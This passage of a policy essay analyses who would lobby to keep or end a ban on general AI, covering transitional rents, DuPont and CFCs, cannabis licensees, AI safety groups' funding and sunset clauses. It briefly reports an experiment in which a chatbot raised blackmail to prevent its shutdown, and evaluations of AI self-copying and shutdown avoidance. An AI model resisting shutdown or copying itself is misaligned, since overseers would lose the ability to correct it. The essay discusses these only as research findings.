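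*Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) describes how Alaska considered paying its oil money directly to residents, then realised that any American could move there and claim a share. Newcomers would have kept arriving until the payment was no longer worth the move. Saudi Arabia did not have this problem because it could refuse immigrants.

The scarce asset for toolmakers might be hospital records that no rival can obtain, a patent, or a licence that the regulator grants to only a few firms. A regulator could make licences scarce by accident. Peltzman observes that safety rules with high fixed costs, such as those for new drugs, favour large firms over small ones even when the rules do some good. Requiring an expensive test for every AI tool could have the same effect.

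### The transitional gains trap

When entry to a market is limited, the extra profit this gives existing firms becomes part of the price of buying one. Gordon Tullock named the resulting problem the transitional gains trap in 1975.

Suppose investors expect toolmakers to earn a rent of $2 billion a year indefinitely, and discount future income at 10% a year. The rent is then worth $2 billion / 0.10 = $20 billion, and the total value of the toolmakers' shares rises by that much when the ban takes effect. The people who own the shares at that moment receive the whole gain. Later buyers pay $20 billion more for the shares and get an extra $2 billion a year, a 10% return they could have earned elsewhere. If Congress then lifts the ban, they lose $20 billion even though they never made an unusual profit.

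Many of the shareholders who would lose from repeal might be pension savers, who would make sympathetic witnesses at a hearing. Shareholders would also have a strong reason to pay for lobbying, because a campaign that reduced the chance of repeal by one percentage point would be worth $200 million to them on average.

Repeal would still benefit society. In this example customers would gain $3 billion a year, worth $30 billion at the same discount rate, so they could fully compensate the shareholders and still be $10 billion better off. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, argues that the trap persists because it is hard to make a credible promise of compensation. Fernandez and Rodrik's voters faced the same obstacle. But governments sometimes overcome it. In 2004 the United States abolished its tobacco quotas, which dated from the 1930s, and agreed to pay quota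 holders and growers about $10 billion over ten years, funded by a levy on tobacco companies.

The $20 billion also depends on investors believing that the ban will last. If they think there is a 10% chance each year that it will end before that year's rent is paid, the value falls to $9 billion, the solution of V = 0.9 × (2 + V) / 1.1. Someone who buys at that price earns about 22% in each year that the ban survives. That buyer has a weaker claim to compensation if the ban is repealed, because the higher return was already payment for that risk. A legislature that says clearly and often that a ban is temporary therefore makes the trap smaller, provided investors believe it.

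Taxi licensing is the classic real case. New York City limited the number of taxi medallions, the permits that allow a cab to pick up passengers in the street, and drivers borrowed heavily to buy them. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, concluded that the city could no longer deregulate without wiping out drivers' savings, and called the harm from such schemes irreversible. Ten years later, Uber and similar services were offering rides without medallions, and a permit that had sold for about $1 million lost most of its value. Yandle had named new technology as one thing that can break up a coalition behind a rule. Toolmakers could face something similar if general AI from abroad reached their customers despite the ban.

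### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 two scientists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont spent the next decade arguing against new limits, then changed its position in 1986. The case is a useful test of Yandle's theory because the company left a written record.

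The CFC business had become less attractive by then. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), an American ban on most CFC aerosols had left producers with too much capacity, and prices had barely moved in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont knew of possible substitutes but had stopped funding work on them, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. The company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Even so, they would add little to the price of a refrigerator, and only a handful of chemical companies had the skill to make them.

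In September 1986, DuPont issued a position statement supporting a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. The company gave scientific reasons, but also complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives" to sell substitutes, and estimated that they could be on the market in about five years if that changed. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Dialogue Earth reports that the head of DuPont's Freon division described "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". By 1991, the company's executives were encouraging the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up the phase-out.

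The treaty also created extra profit on the old product. The EPA gave the right to keep making CFCs to the five domestic producers and the importers in proportion to their 1986 output, according to a comment by staff of the Federal Trade Commission. Prices would rise as supply shrank, and EPA officials estimated that the producers would make $7.2 billion in extra profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont said it expected no windfall. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, which took some of that profit. The tax raised $360 million in its first year and more than $1 billion in 1994, according to ILSR, a research and advocacy group.

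Profit was probably not DuPont's only reason for supporting the Montreal Protocol. Its scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and the company feared a stricter American law if there were no treaty. It also could not be sure of profiting from substitutes. Electronics firms switched to cleaning with water instead of buying one, and Congress restricted some of the replacement chemicals. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* finds that the Protocol increased research on alternatives, and disputes the common account that substitutes were ready beforehand. DuPont seems to have bet that it would do better than its rivals under a restriction it expected anyway.

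The DuPont case supports Yandle's account of how coalitions form. It is weaker evidence that such coalitions keep a rule in place after it is no longer needed, because the ozone layer still needs protecting. DuPont also made both the banned product and its replacements, and changed sides only once the banned product was barely profitable. An AI company that earned most of its money from general models would have no such reason to switch.

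### Medical-cannabis licensees

Licensed sellers of medical cannabis in New York resisted competition more directly. The state at first allowed only five companies to grow and sell the drug to patients. When it moved to license five more in 2017, the existing companies' trade association sued to stop it, arguing that there were too few patients to support more sellers. The state licensed the new companies anyway.

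The association later urged Governor Andrew Cuomo's office to forbid home growing if the state legalised recreational cannabis. Its policy statement, which the news site Marijuana Moment published in 2019, argued that home growing would help the illegal market and reduce tax revenue. These concerns were reasonable, but people who grow their own cannabis also don't buy it from licensed companies. New York legalised recreational use in 2021 and allowed home growing.

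Licensed companies supported some kinds of market opening. In Florida, the largest medical cannabis seller, Trulieve, gave more than $140 million to a 2024 campaign to legalise recreational use. The measure would have let existing medical sellers serve the new customers, while leaving the legislature to decide whether to license anyone else. It won about 56% of the vote but needed 60%. In New York, several medical operators sued the state in 2023 because it had shut them out by reserving the first recreational shop licences mainly for people with past cannabis convictions. They asked the court to open applications to everybody.

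These companies judged the law by whether it brought them more customers and fewer competitors. Toolmakers might likewise seek permission to use more powerful systems themselves and object when others received it, rather than defend a ban on general AI as a whole. Reviewers who looked only for firms opposing repeal would miss this. New York's licensees lost the disputes over new competitors and home growing, so having a rent to protect did not guarantee political success.

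### Why toolmakers might not defend a ban

Many companies that sell AI tools do not make the model inside them. Grok Build, the coding tool described earlier, runs partly on OpenAI's models, and a ban that covered those models would remove much of what the tool offers. Other companies make both tool AI and general AI. Google, for example, developed AlphaFold and also develops the general Gemini models.

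| Type of firm | Effect of a ban on general AI | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a tool built on its own narrow model | Loses a potential rival | Keep the ban |
| Sells a tool built on another company's general model | May lose its supplier | Oppose the ban, unless existing models stay legal |
| Makes both tools and general models | Loses one business and may gain in the other | Depends on which business is worth more |
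| Makes AI chips | Probably sells fewer chips | Oppose the ban |

Whether tool companies that rely on another firm's model support a ban depends on which models it forbids. If it forbids only models more capable than today's, a company that sells a coding tool can keep its current model and no longer has to worry that next year's model will do the whole job without the tool. That company might then support the ban more strongly than a firm with its own narrow model.

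Companies that lost from a ban would start with far more money to spend than those that gained. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, although Meta's figure covers all its interests, not just AI. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours stronger AI safeguards, but Anthropic's chief executive opposes a halt. Irreplaceable's campaign for a halt has a seven-figure budget, according to CityNews.

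Nvidia's recent experience shows that a restricted firm can get the rules loosened, but that the change may not last. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, but none had shipped. By November, members of both parties were pressing for tighter controls, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

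Lobbying spending before a ban is a poor guide to spending ten years into one, because by then many general AI developers would have closed or moved into tools. Some of these firms might still want the ban lifted because they would expect to lead the new market. But if foreign laboratories had overtaken them during the ban, they might prefer to keep it, especially if it also covered imports. DuPont's support for the ozone treaty depended partly on assurances that European producers would not gain an advantage from it. Coate and Morris's model of policy persistence also supports this, since firms that have paid to adapt to a rule will pay more to keep it.

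### Reducing the rent

Because the lobby depends on the rent, the most direct remedy is to allow free entry to the tool market. A regulator could license any number of tools that met a published standard, with fees and tests that a small company could afford. Competition would then remove most of the $20 billion in the example. Some of the lobby would remain, because firms would still have built products that general AI could make worthless. A toolmaker that had spent $500 million on software with no other use could lose all of it if the ban were repealed, even if it had never earned a rent.

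If the regulator has to limit numbers, it can make the licences temporary. A five-year licence to earn $2 billion a year is worth about $7.6 billion at the start and $1.8 billion with one year left, so its owners would have less to defend as it neared expiry. People buy leases and patents that are certain to lose their value, although Kay doubted that anyone would buy such an asset. A more serious problem is that holders will ask for renewal, and if investors expect them to get it, the licence's value rises back towards $20 billion. Holding a new competition each time a licence expires would prevent that, although firms might then avoid tools that take longer than five years to pay off.

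Selling permanent licences by auction would raise money for the government but make the trap worse. The winning bidders would pay about $20 billion up front, so like the later shareholders they would have a large sum to lose without having made an unusual profit. An annual fee of $1.8 billion would avoid this by leaving the licensees with rent worth only $2 billion. The EPA considered both fees and auctions for CFCs, and DuPont objected that charges would slow the development of alternatives. Toolmakers would probably argue that too high a fee would discourage useful products, and the regulator would know only roughly how large the rent was.

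Governments have also tried to buy off existing licensees. Kay describes a plan in Dublin to give established taxi operators new licences that they could sell to newcomers. The Irish High Court struck it down in 2000, and the government then opened the market to anyone who qualified. It later offered hardship payments of up to €15,000. Dublin escaped the trap because a court took the choice away from politicians, but drivers who had recently bought licences lost considerable money.

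Disclosure would help reviewers whatever the size of the rent. The US House of Representatives requires private witnesses to report related federal contracts and payments from foreign governments. A review of an AI ban could similarly require firms that testify to state how much of their revenue comes from products that compete with general AI, which general models they rely on, and which other witnesses or campaign groups they fund. Firms should also have to submit the data behind their claims, because a reviewer who knows only about their financial interest might discount good evidence. DuPont, for example, had a financial interest in limits on CFCs and was right that unchecked growth would damage the ozone layer.

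## AI safety organizations as an interested party

A hearing on whether to renew an AI restriction would probably include AI safety organizations as well as toolmakers. These are mostly non-profits that study how AI could escape human control, test new models or campaign for tighter rules. Critics argue that nobody should rely on these groups to say when the danger has passed, because their funding, jobs and reputations depend on the danger.

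### The charge

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, used Yandle's distinction between "Baptists", who support a regulation on moral grounds, and "bootleggers", who profit from it. He argued that some of the apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, and wrote of professional AI safety experts: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

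In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic, writing that it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). A month later he extended the charge to non-profits, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. The donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee.

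As evidence that this money changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap shows little about the donors' influence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, itself an AI safety group, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships. That ranking would be odd if the donors had changed public opinion.

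Critics renewed the charge in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but alleges that an organised network planned the publicity. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes a similar allegation about a July open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories called for a slowdown. Two non-profits with ties to effective altruism did help to organise the letter, but such coordination is normal in a campaign, and the signatories worked for companies that a slowdown would hurt.

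Other critics think that talk of extinction helps the industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who held off regulation by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do the same by filling public debate with possible future risks. Sacks believes the same warnings are a way to obtain regulation. Different companies could be using them for different ends, but a reviewer could not assume from the warnings alone whether the people giving them would gain from more regulation or less.

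### Who pays for the groups

Most of the money comes from a few donors. The largest is Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The figures below come from AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, and earlier reporting. They cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

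| Organisation | Money | Source | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $336 million to AI safety research, as of September 2025 | AlgorithmWatch | Funds research, including at AI companies |
| METR | $71 million in new commitments over six months, as of September 2026 | Protos | Tests models |
| Redwood Research | $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as of September 2026 | Stan | Research; investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents |
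| Future of Life Institute | Plans to spend $100,000 a month on media projects, as of April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer | Campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| Irreplaceable | Seven-figure campaign budget in 2026 | CityNews | Campaigns for a halt to all frontier development |

The Future of Life Institute depends less on annual donations than most groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $665 million at the time.

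Some people in the field oppose a ban. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a moratorium would be ineffective without a way to verify it, and that rival powers would be unlikely to hold back. Matthew Barnett, who estimated the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%, was working for Epoch AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, so a safety donor's funding evidently did not oblige him to support a halt.

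The donors also have money in the companies that a ban would restrict. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic to a non-profit vehicle. That stake would be worth up to about $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a ban halved Anthropic's value, the non-profit would lose up to about $3.9 billion, more than 50 times METR's new commitments. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, but their price affects how much the non-profit can give away. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI.

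An organisation that tests AI models does best when AI is worrying enough to need testing but also makes the organisation's donors rich. It therefore has reasons to support safety rules and to oppose a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company's safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose solutions that would hurt them much. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, made a similar complaint about METR, alleging that its funding links to Anthropic explain its favourable reviews of the company. Protos reported the allegation without checking it. METR says it takes no money from AI laboratories, although they let it use their models free of charge.

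### Interest, judgement and error

The charge against AI safety groups combines three claims: that they have an interest in AI being dangerous, that this interest distorts their judgement, and that their conclusions are therefore wrong. The first is largely true of groups that exist to campaign against the danger, but more complicated for groups that test models.

There is good evidence from medicine that an interest can affect judgement. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, and found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results. But many of the sponsored drugs worked, so rejecting every drug with a sponsored trial would have been a serious mistake.

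To produce comparable evidence on AI safety groups, studies would have to set the groups' findings against those of researchers with no stake, who are hard to find. They would also have to allow for people choosing jobs that match what they already believe. Goertzel says Coxon believed in the danger long before he worked at Anthropic. If so, his salary cannot explain his belief, although working among people who agree with him could still have strengthened it.

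The pressure to attract attention is easier to see. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered an experiment by Anthropic in which a chatbot raised blackmail as a way to prevent its shutdown. The video did poorly. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A reviewer who read the paper would be less exposed to this distortion than a legislator who saw the video.

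Even a proven bias would not show that a conclusion was wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that a danger remains or has passed. An independent laboratory gives the right answer 90% of the time. A safety group reports danger 99% of the time when the danger remains and 60% of the time when it has passed. The probability of danger after each report would be:

| Report | From the laboratory | From the safety group |
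|---|---|---|
| "The danger remains" | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90% | 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60) = 62% |
| "The danger has passed" | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90) = 10% | 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.40) = 2% |

The group's warning is weaker evidence than the laboratory's, but it still raises the probability of danger. If the group warned of danger every time, its warning would leave the probability at 50%. On these figures, the group would rarely say by mistake that the danger had passed, so that statement would be more convincing from the group than from the laboratory. Reviewers would lose this evidence if they excluded safety groups for having an interest.

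### The March of Dimes and groups that closed

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later called the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. It raised money from the public and paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a large trial showed to be effective in 1955. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to under 6,000 in 1957.

The sociologist David Sills studied March of Dimes volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), published as the foundation's original purpose, fighting polio, was disappearing. The foundation faced the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job, according to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. It responded in 1958 by turning to birth defects, premature births and infant mortality, according to EBSCO's *March of Dimes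 begins*.

The March of Dimes is evidence for the critics' view that a successful organisation looks for reasons to continue. But it paid for the research that made its polio campaign unnecessary, then chose another problem rather than exaggerating polio to survive. An AI safety group could similarly move from extinction to job losses or fraud, which would do little to keep an obsolete ban in place. A group that could not change its subject would pose a greater risk of prolonging the ban. A foundation with thousands of local volunteers can raise money for almost any children's disease, but a small institute whose staff have spent their careers on one theory of AI risk has fewer alternatives.

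Some groups do close. Freedom to Marry was founded in 2003 to win marriage rights for same-sex couples across the United States, and it shut down in early 2016, after the Supreme Court recognised those rights in June 2015. It had a clear aim, and its staff could find work with other gay rights organisations.

In May 1865 William Lloyd Garrison, president of the American Anti-Slavery Society, proposed dissolving it because slavery was ending. Most members disagreed, since freed people still could not vote in much of the country, and the society continued until after the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred racial discrimination in voting, took effect in 1870. The members who wanted to continue had a strong case, even though continuing also kept their organisation alive.

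An AI safety group that campaigned for a treaty would know when it had succeeded, whereas one that campaigned for "safe AI" could argue about that indefinitely. Once the treaty was in place, though, the group that campaigned for it might want to defend it.

### Stakes on the other side

AI developers have far more money at stake than safety groups do. At the $965 billion valuation, 1% of Anthropic is worth more than nine times the $1 billion that Weiss-Blatt attributes to the donors. The safety groups' critics have interests too. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo points out. Shyam Sankar, another critic, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and companies. He accuses effective altruists of trying to take control of AI from ordinary Americans, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*.

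Developers' larger stakes do not make safety groups impartial, and averaging two biased accounts does not produce the truth. But those stakes do weaken the case for discounting only one side. Some of the warnings also come from people who lost money by giving them. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, according to the account that Goertzel set out to challenge. Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction publicly, which would be strange if the fear were a marketing device. This is evidence against the marketing theory but does not disprove it, because a company might also want to control a message it found useful.

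### A ban that its advocates say should end

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, they say it cannot, because they expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or that somebody would evade the ban. They also think a permanent ban would be a poor choice, because humanity's descendants should be free to "explore the stars". In another page, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they limit their opposition to building superintelligence to "anything like today's world".

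Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred way out of a ban is to use the time it provides to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are good enough to build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. This answers critics who think that all advocates of a ban want it to last forever. It does not answer those who fear that a ban would last for decades, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves discuss holding out for that long. They propose no test for deciding when researchers have become intelligent enough, and no body to apply one. If biotechnology fell short of their hopes, they could defend the ban for the rest of their careers without contradicting anything they had written.

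### Safeguards

A review could ask safety groups for the same disclosures as toolmakers, with some additions. A reviewer needs to know what donors own as well as who they are, as Moskovitz's Anthropic shares show. Staff should also disclose shares from previous jobs at AI companies.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In experiments that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Reviewers should therefore use disclosures to decide which claims to check independently, rather than roughly discounting the claims in their heads.

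Groups could also state in advance what evidence would change their minds. Andreessen asked believers in catastrophic risk, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" It is a fair question, and some believers have no good answer. But he calls the idea that AI could decide to kill people a category error, and it is hard to see what evidence would change his mind either. A review could require both sides to name results they would accept, such as a set number of tests in which a model that could resist shutdown did not. A group could set a standard that nobody could meet, so the review should also ask outside experts whether each standard is attainable. A group that had committed itself would find it harder to invent a new objection when the results arrived.

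Hearing opposed experts together can help identify such tests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which according to The Stanford Review gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, tried this in a project it published in 2024. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for several weeks of discussion. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The discussion barely narrowed the gap, but it identified questions whose early answers would change both groups' estimates. One was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

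Putting experts side by side can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects that a documentary about AI set the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky as if their views deserved equal weight. Asking experts for predictions solves part of this problem, because the review can give more weight to those whose earlier forecasts were accurate. This works poorly for forecasts of the catastrophe itself, since nobody would be left to score them if it happened, so the predictions would have to concern smaller events that both sides expected to be informative.

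## Sunset clauses: what an expiry date changes

Toolmakers, agencies and safety groups may all want to keep an AI restriction, but their influence depends partly on whether it has an end date. With a sunset clause, they have to win a renewal instead of only preventing a repeal.

### What counts as a sunset clause

A sunset clause ends a rule by default, whereas a review clause leaves it in force. For example, an official might have to report in 2029 on a halt, but the halt would continue unless somebody acted on the report. A pause that ends when certain conditions are met, such as Sanders and Casar's, has no end date known in advance.

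A funding rider is a provision in a spending bill that forbids an agency to use money for a particular purpose, such as licensing general AI. The agency keeps its legal power to issue licences but cannot use it until the rider lapses, usually after a year. To keep the ban, Congress must renew the rider, but it can do so by passing the whole spending bill, without a separate vote on AI. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) treats annual spending as functionally similar to temporary legislation and notes that some of it receives little sustained attention.

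### The effect of the default

Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default. A temporary law lapses unless it is renewed, and a permanent law continues unless it is repealed. Renewing or repealing a federal law normally takes the House, the Senate and the president. If each independently favours keeping an AI halt with probability one half, a halt with an expiry date has a one in eight chance of being renewed, while a permanent halt has a seven in eight chance of surviving a repeal attempt.

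- A permanent halt ends only if all three want to end it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. It survives a repeal vote with probability 0.875.
- An expiring halt continues only if all three want to keep it, so its probability of renewal is 0.125.

The halt is seven times as likely to survive without an expiry date as with one, even when everyone's opinion of it stays the same. Elbridge Gerry made the underlying point in Congress in 1789, when he argued that without an end date, a single chamber or the president could block the repeal of a tax on imports.

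If each of the three bodies independently favours the halt with probability p, a permanent halt survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)³ and an expiring one with probability p³. The difference, 3p(1 − p), is the probability that the bodies disagree, because when they agree they get what they want under either default.

A value of p = 0.5 is probably too low for a halt that the same three bodies recently passed. At p = 0.9, a permanent halt survives 99.9% of the time and an expiring one 73% of the time. The expiring halt would still have only a 28% chance of being renewed four times in a row.

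The three bodies do not really decide independently, since one party may control them all and they react to the same news. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they share a single view, which is equally likely to be for or against the halt, and a 40% chance that they decide independently as before. The results are then:

- permanent halt survives: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.65
- expiring halt is renewed: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.35

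If they always agreed, both figures would be 0.5 and the expiry date would make no difference. An expiry date therefore matters most under divided government, which the United States will have from January. Renewing a halt that expired in 2027 would require President Trump's signature, and he opposes such rules. A permanent halt would survive unless both Democratic chambers voted to end it.

The model also omits what happens after the rule lapses. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal process and finds that renewal depends on which permanent policy would then apply and whether certain key legislators can accept it. Suppose a senator rates a halt at 4 out of 10, a licensing system at 7 and no federal rule at 1. The senator votes to renew the halt if no federal rule would replace it, but lets it lapse if a permanent licensing law would take over. Drafters can therefore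 make renewal more or less likely by changing the permanent policy, without changing the halt itself.

### Information, debate and easier passage

Gersen argues that expiry dates reduce errors when legislators are uncertain, because they know at least as much at the renewal vote as they did at the start. But they may not use what they have learned. Gersen himself notes that Congress kept extending a tax credit for employers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. In *Lasting Legislation*, the main reply to Gersen, Kysar (2011) adds that Congress can correct a permanent law too, citing the ban on HIV-positive travellers entering the United States, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008. But that correction took fifteen years, so the example also suggests why somebody might want a deadline.

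A temporary rule can also produce misleading evidence about a permanent one. A developer that expects an AI halt to end in two years may keep its staff and wait, which makes the economic cost of a halt look lower than it would be if the halt were permanent. Gersen expects expiry dates to work better when the useful evidence comes from sources other than the rule's own effects, such as scientific research. On that reasoning, an expiry date is better suited to a halt meant to give safety researchers time than to one meant to show how the economy would manage without general AI.

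Another claimed benefit is that a deadline forces a debate. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding partly because Congress would have to vote openly on whether to keep an army, which would give opponents a chance to alert the public. Gersen, citing a 1992 article by Christine DeGregorio, reports that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs. But a place on the agenda does not guarantee a serious debate. Gersen finds that some renewals change the law extensively while others change only the date.

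An expiry date can also make a law easier to pass. Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers and set an end date for about half of them. Gersen thinks this approach suits newly recognised risks, because people often overreact to a vivid event, and a temporary law lets legislators respond without committing themselves for long. But he acknowledges that legislators may also examine a law less carefully if they think it will soon end.

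Kysar doubts that overreaction is the usual problem, because people also cling to familiar products, discount distant harms and accept evidence that fits what they already believe, which can lead to too little regulation. If she is right, an AI halt might lapse because the public had stopped thinking about a danger that remained. She also argues that legislators can rarely choose the right length for a law in advance, because they would have to predict when it will start to do more harm than good. She generally presumes against expiry dates, but less strongly for emergency and experimental laws, and a halt adopted after an AI accident could well be both.

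### Repeated payments from lobbies

Kysar's main political objection is that an expiring law lets legislators collect campaign contributions and other support from the same lobbies every time it comes up for renewal. One lobbyist she quotes said that with temporary tax breaks "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". Legislators can also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but repeal takes a great deal of work, so the threat is less believable than a threat to let a law lapse, which takes none. Limits on campaign contributions strengthen the incentive, because several smaller deals over many years can bring in more than one large deal.

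There are two good replies. George Yin, another law professor, argues that legislators can also raise money by threatening permanent laws or offering new ones. Gersen points out that lobbies will pay less for a law that may soon end. Kysar responds to Yin that most legislators deal with only a few rich interest groups, so they cannot simply find new buyers for new laws.

In the earlier example, an AI ban raised toolmakers' profits by $2 billion a year, which would be worth $20 billion if investors expected the ban to last forever. A two-year renewal would be worth only about $3.5 billion, not counting the chance of further renewals. Toolmakers would therefore have less to gain from each fight over the ban but would have to fight more often.

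To renew an expiring ban, the lobby that profits from it would need the support of the House, the Senate and the president, while developers of general AI could end the ban by persuading just one of them. An expiry date therefore shifts power to the developers' lobby, which is already much richer.

### A date that everyone knows

Developers who know when a halt will end can collect chips, data and training methods beforehand and all start training on the same day. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when a two-year halt begins and buys 100,000 more each year. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, its effective computing power on the last day is:

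3 (chips) × 3 × 3 (methods) = 27 times its level at the start

Without the halt, the company would have used that growth gradually, and each new model would have given researchers and regulators some warning about the next. The example's rate of improvement is at the bottom of the range of historical estimates, 3 to 60 times a year, in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). (This is Peter Barnett, who made the case for a long halt with Scher, not Matthew Barnett, who estimated the chance of an indefinite pause.) Those estimates come from years when companies could train large models freely, so progress during a halt would probably be slower. Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would also need some limits on research.

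A race could follow as soon as the halt ended. A company that spent three months testing its first new model would fall behind rivals that did not, and the regulator would receive every company's model at about the same time.

A conditional ending makes stockpiling riskier, because a company cannot be sure when it will be able to use its chips, which lose value as they age. It would not remove the incentive to stockpile, since developers would start preparing once the condition looked close to being met. A fixed date has the advantage of letting regulators hire staff and prepare tests in time.

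### When a lapse cannot be undone

In his paper, Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they later wanted to. He does not discuss expiry dates, but his argument is a strong reason not to let an AI halt lapse automatically.

He argues that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, but the finished model may run on only a few. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fit into about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. He also counts a model as dangerous if it could help build a more dangerous successor, so the first harmful step might not look catastrophic. If a halt lapsed for two months and a company trained such a model, reinstating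 the halt would not undo that.

Barnett also warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it, so he recommends acting early. A restriction with an expiry date can lapse without anyone judging that the danger is over, for example because a chamber ran out of time or attached an unrelated demand to the renewal bill.

The default also determines which mistake is more likely. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each judge correctly, 80% of the time and independently, whether the danger remains:

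| | Danger remains | Danger has passed |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent halt | Ends by mistake: 0.8% | Continues by mistake: 48.8% |
| Expiring halt | Lapses by mistake: 48.8% | Renewed by mistake: 0.8% |

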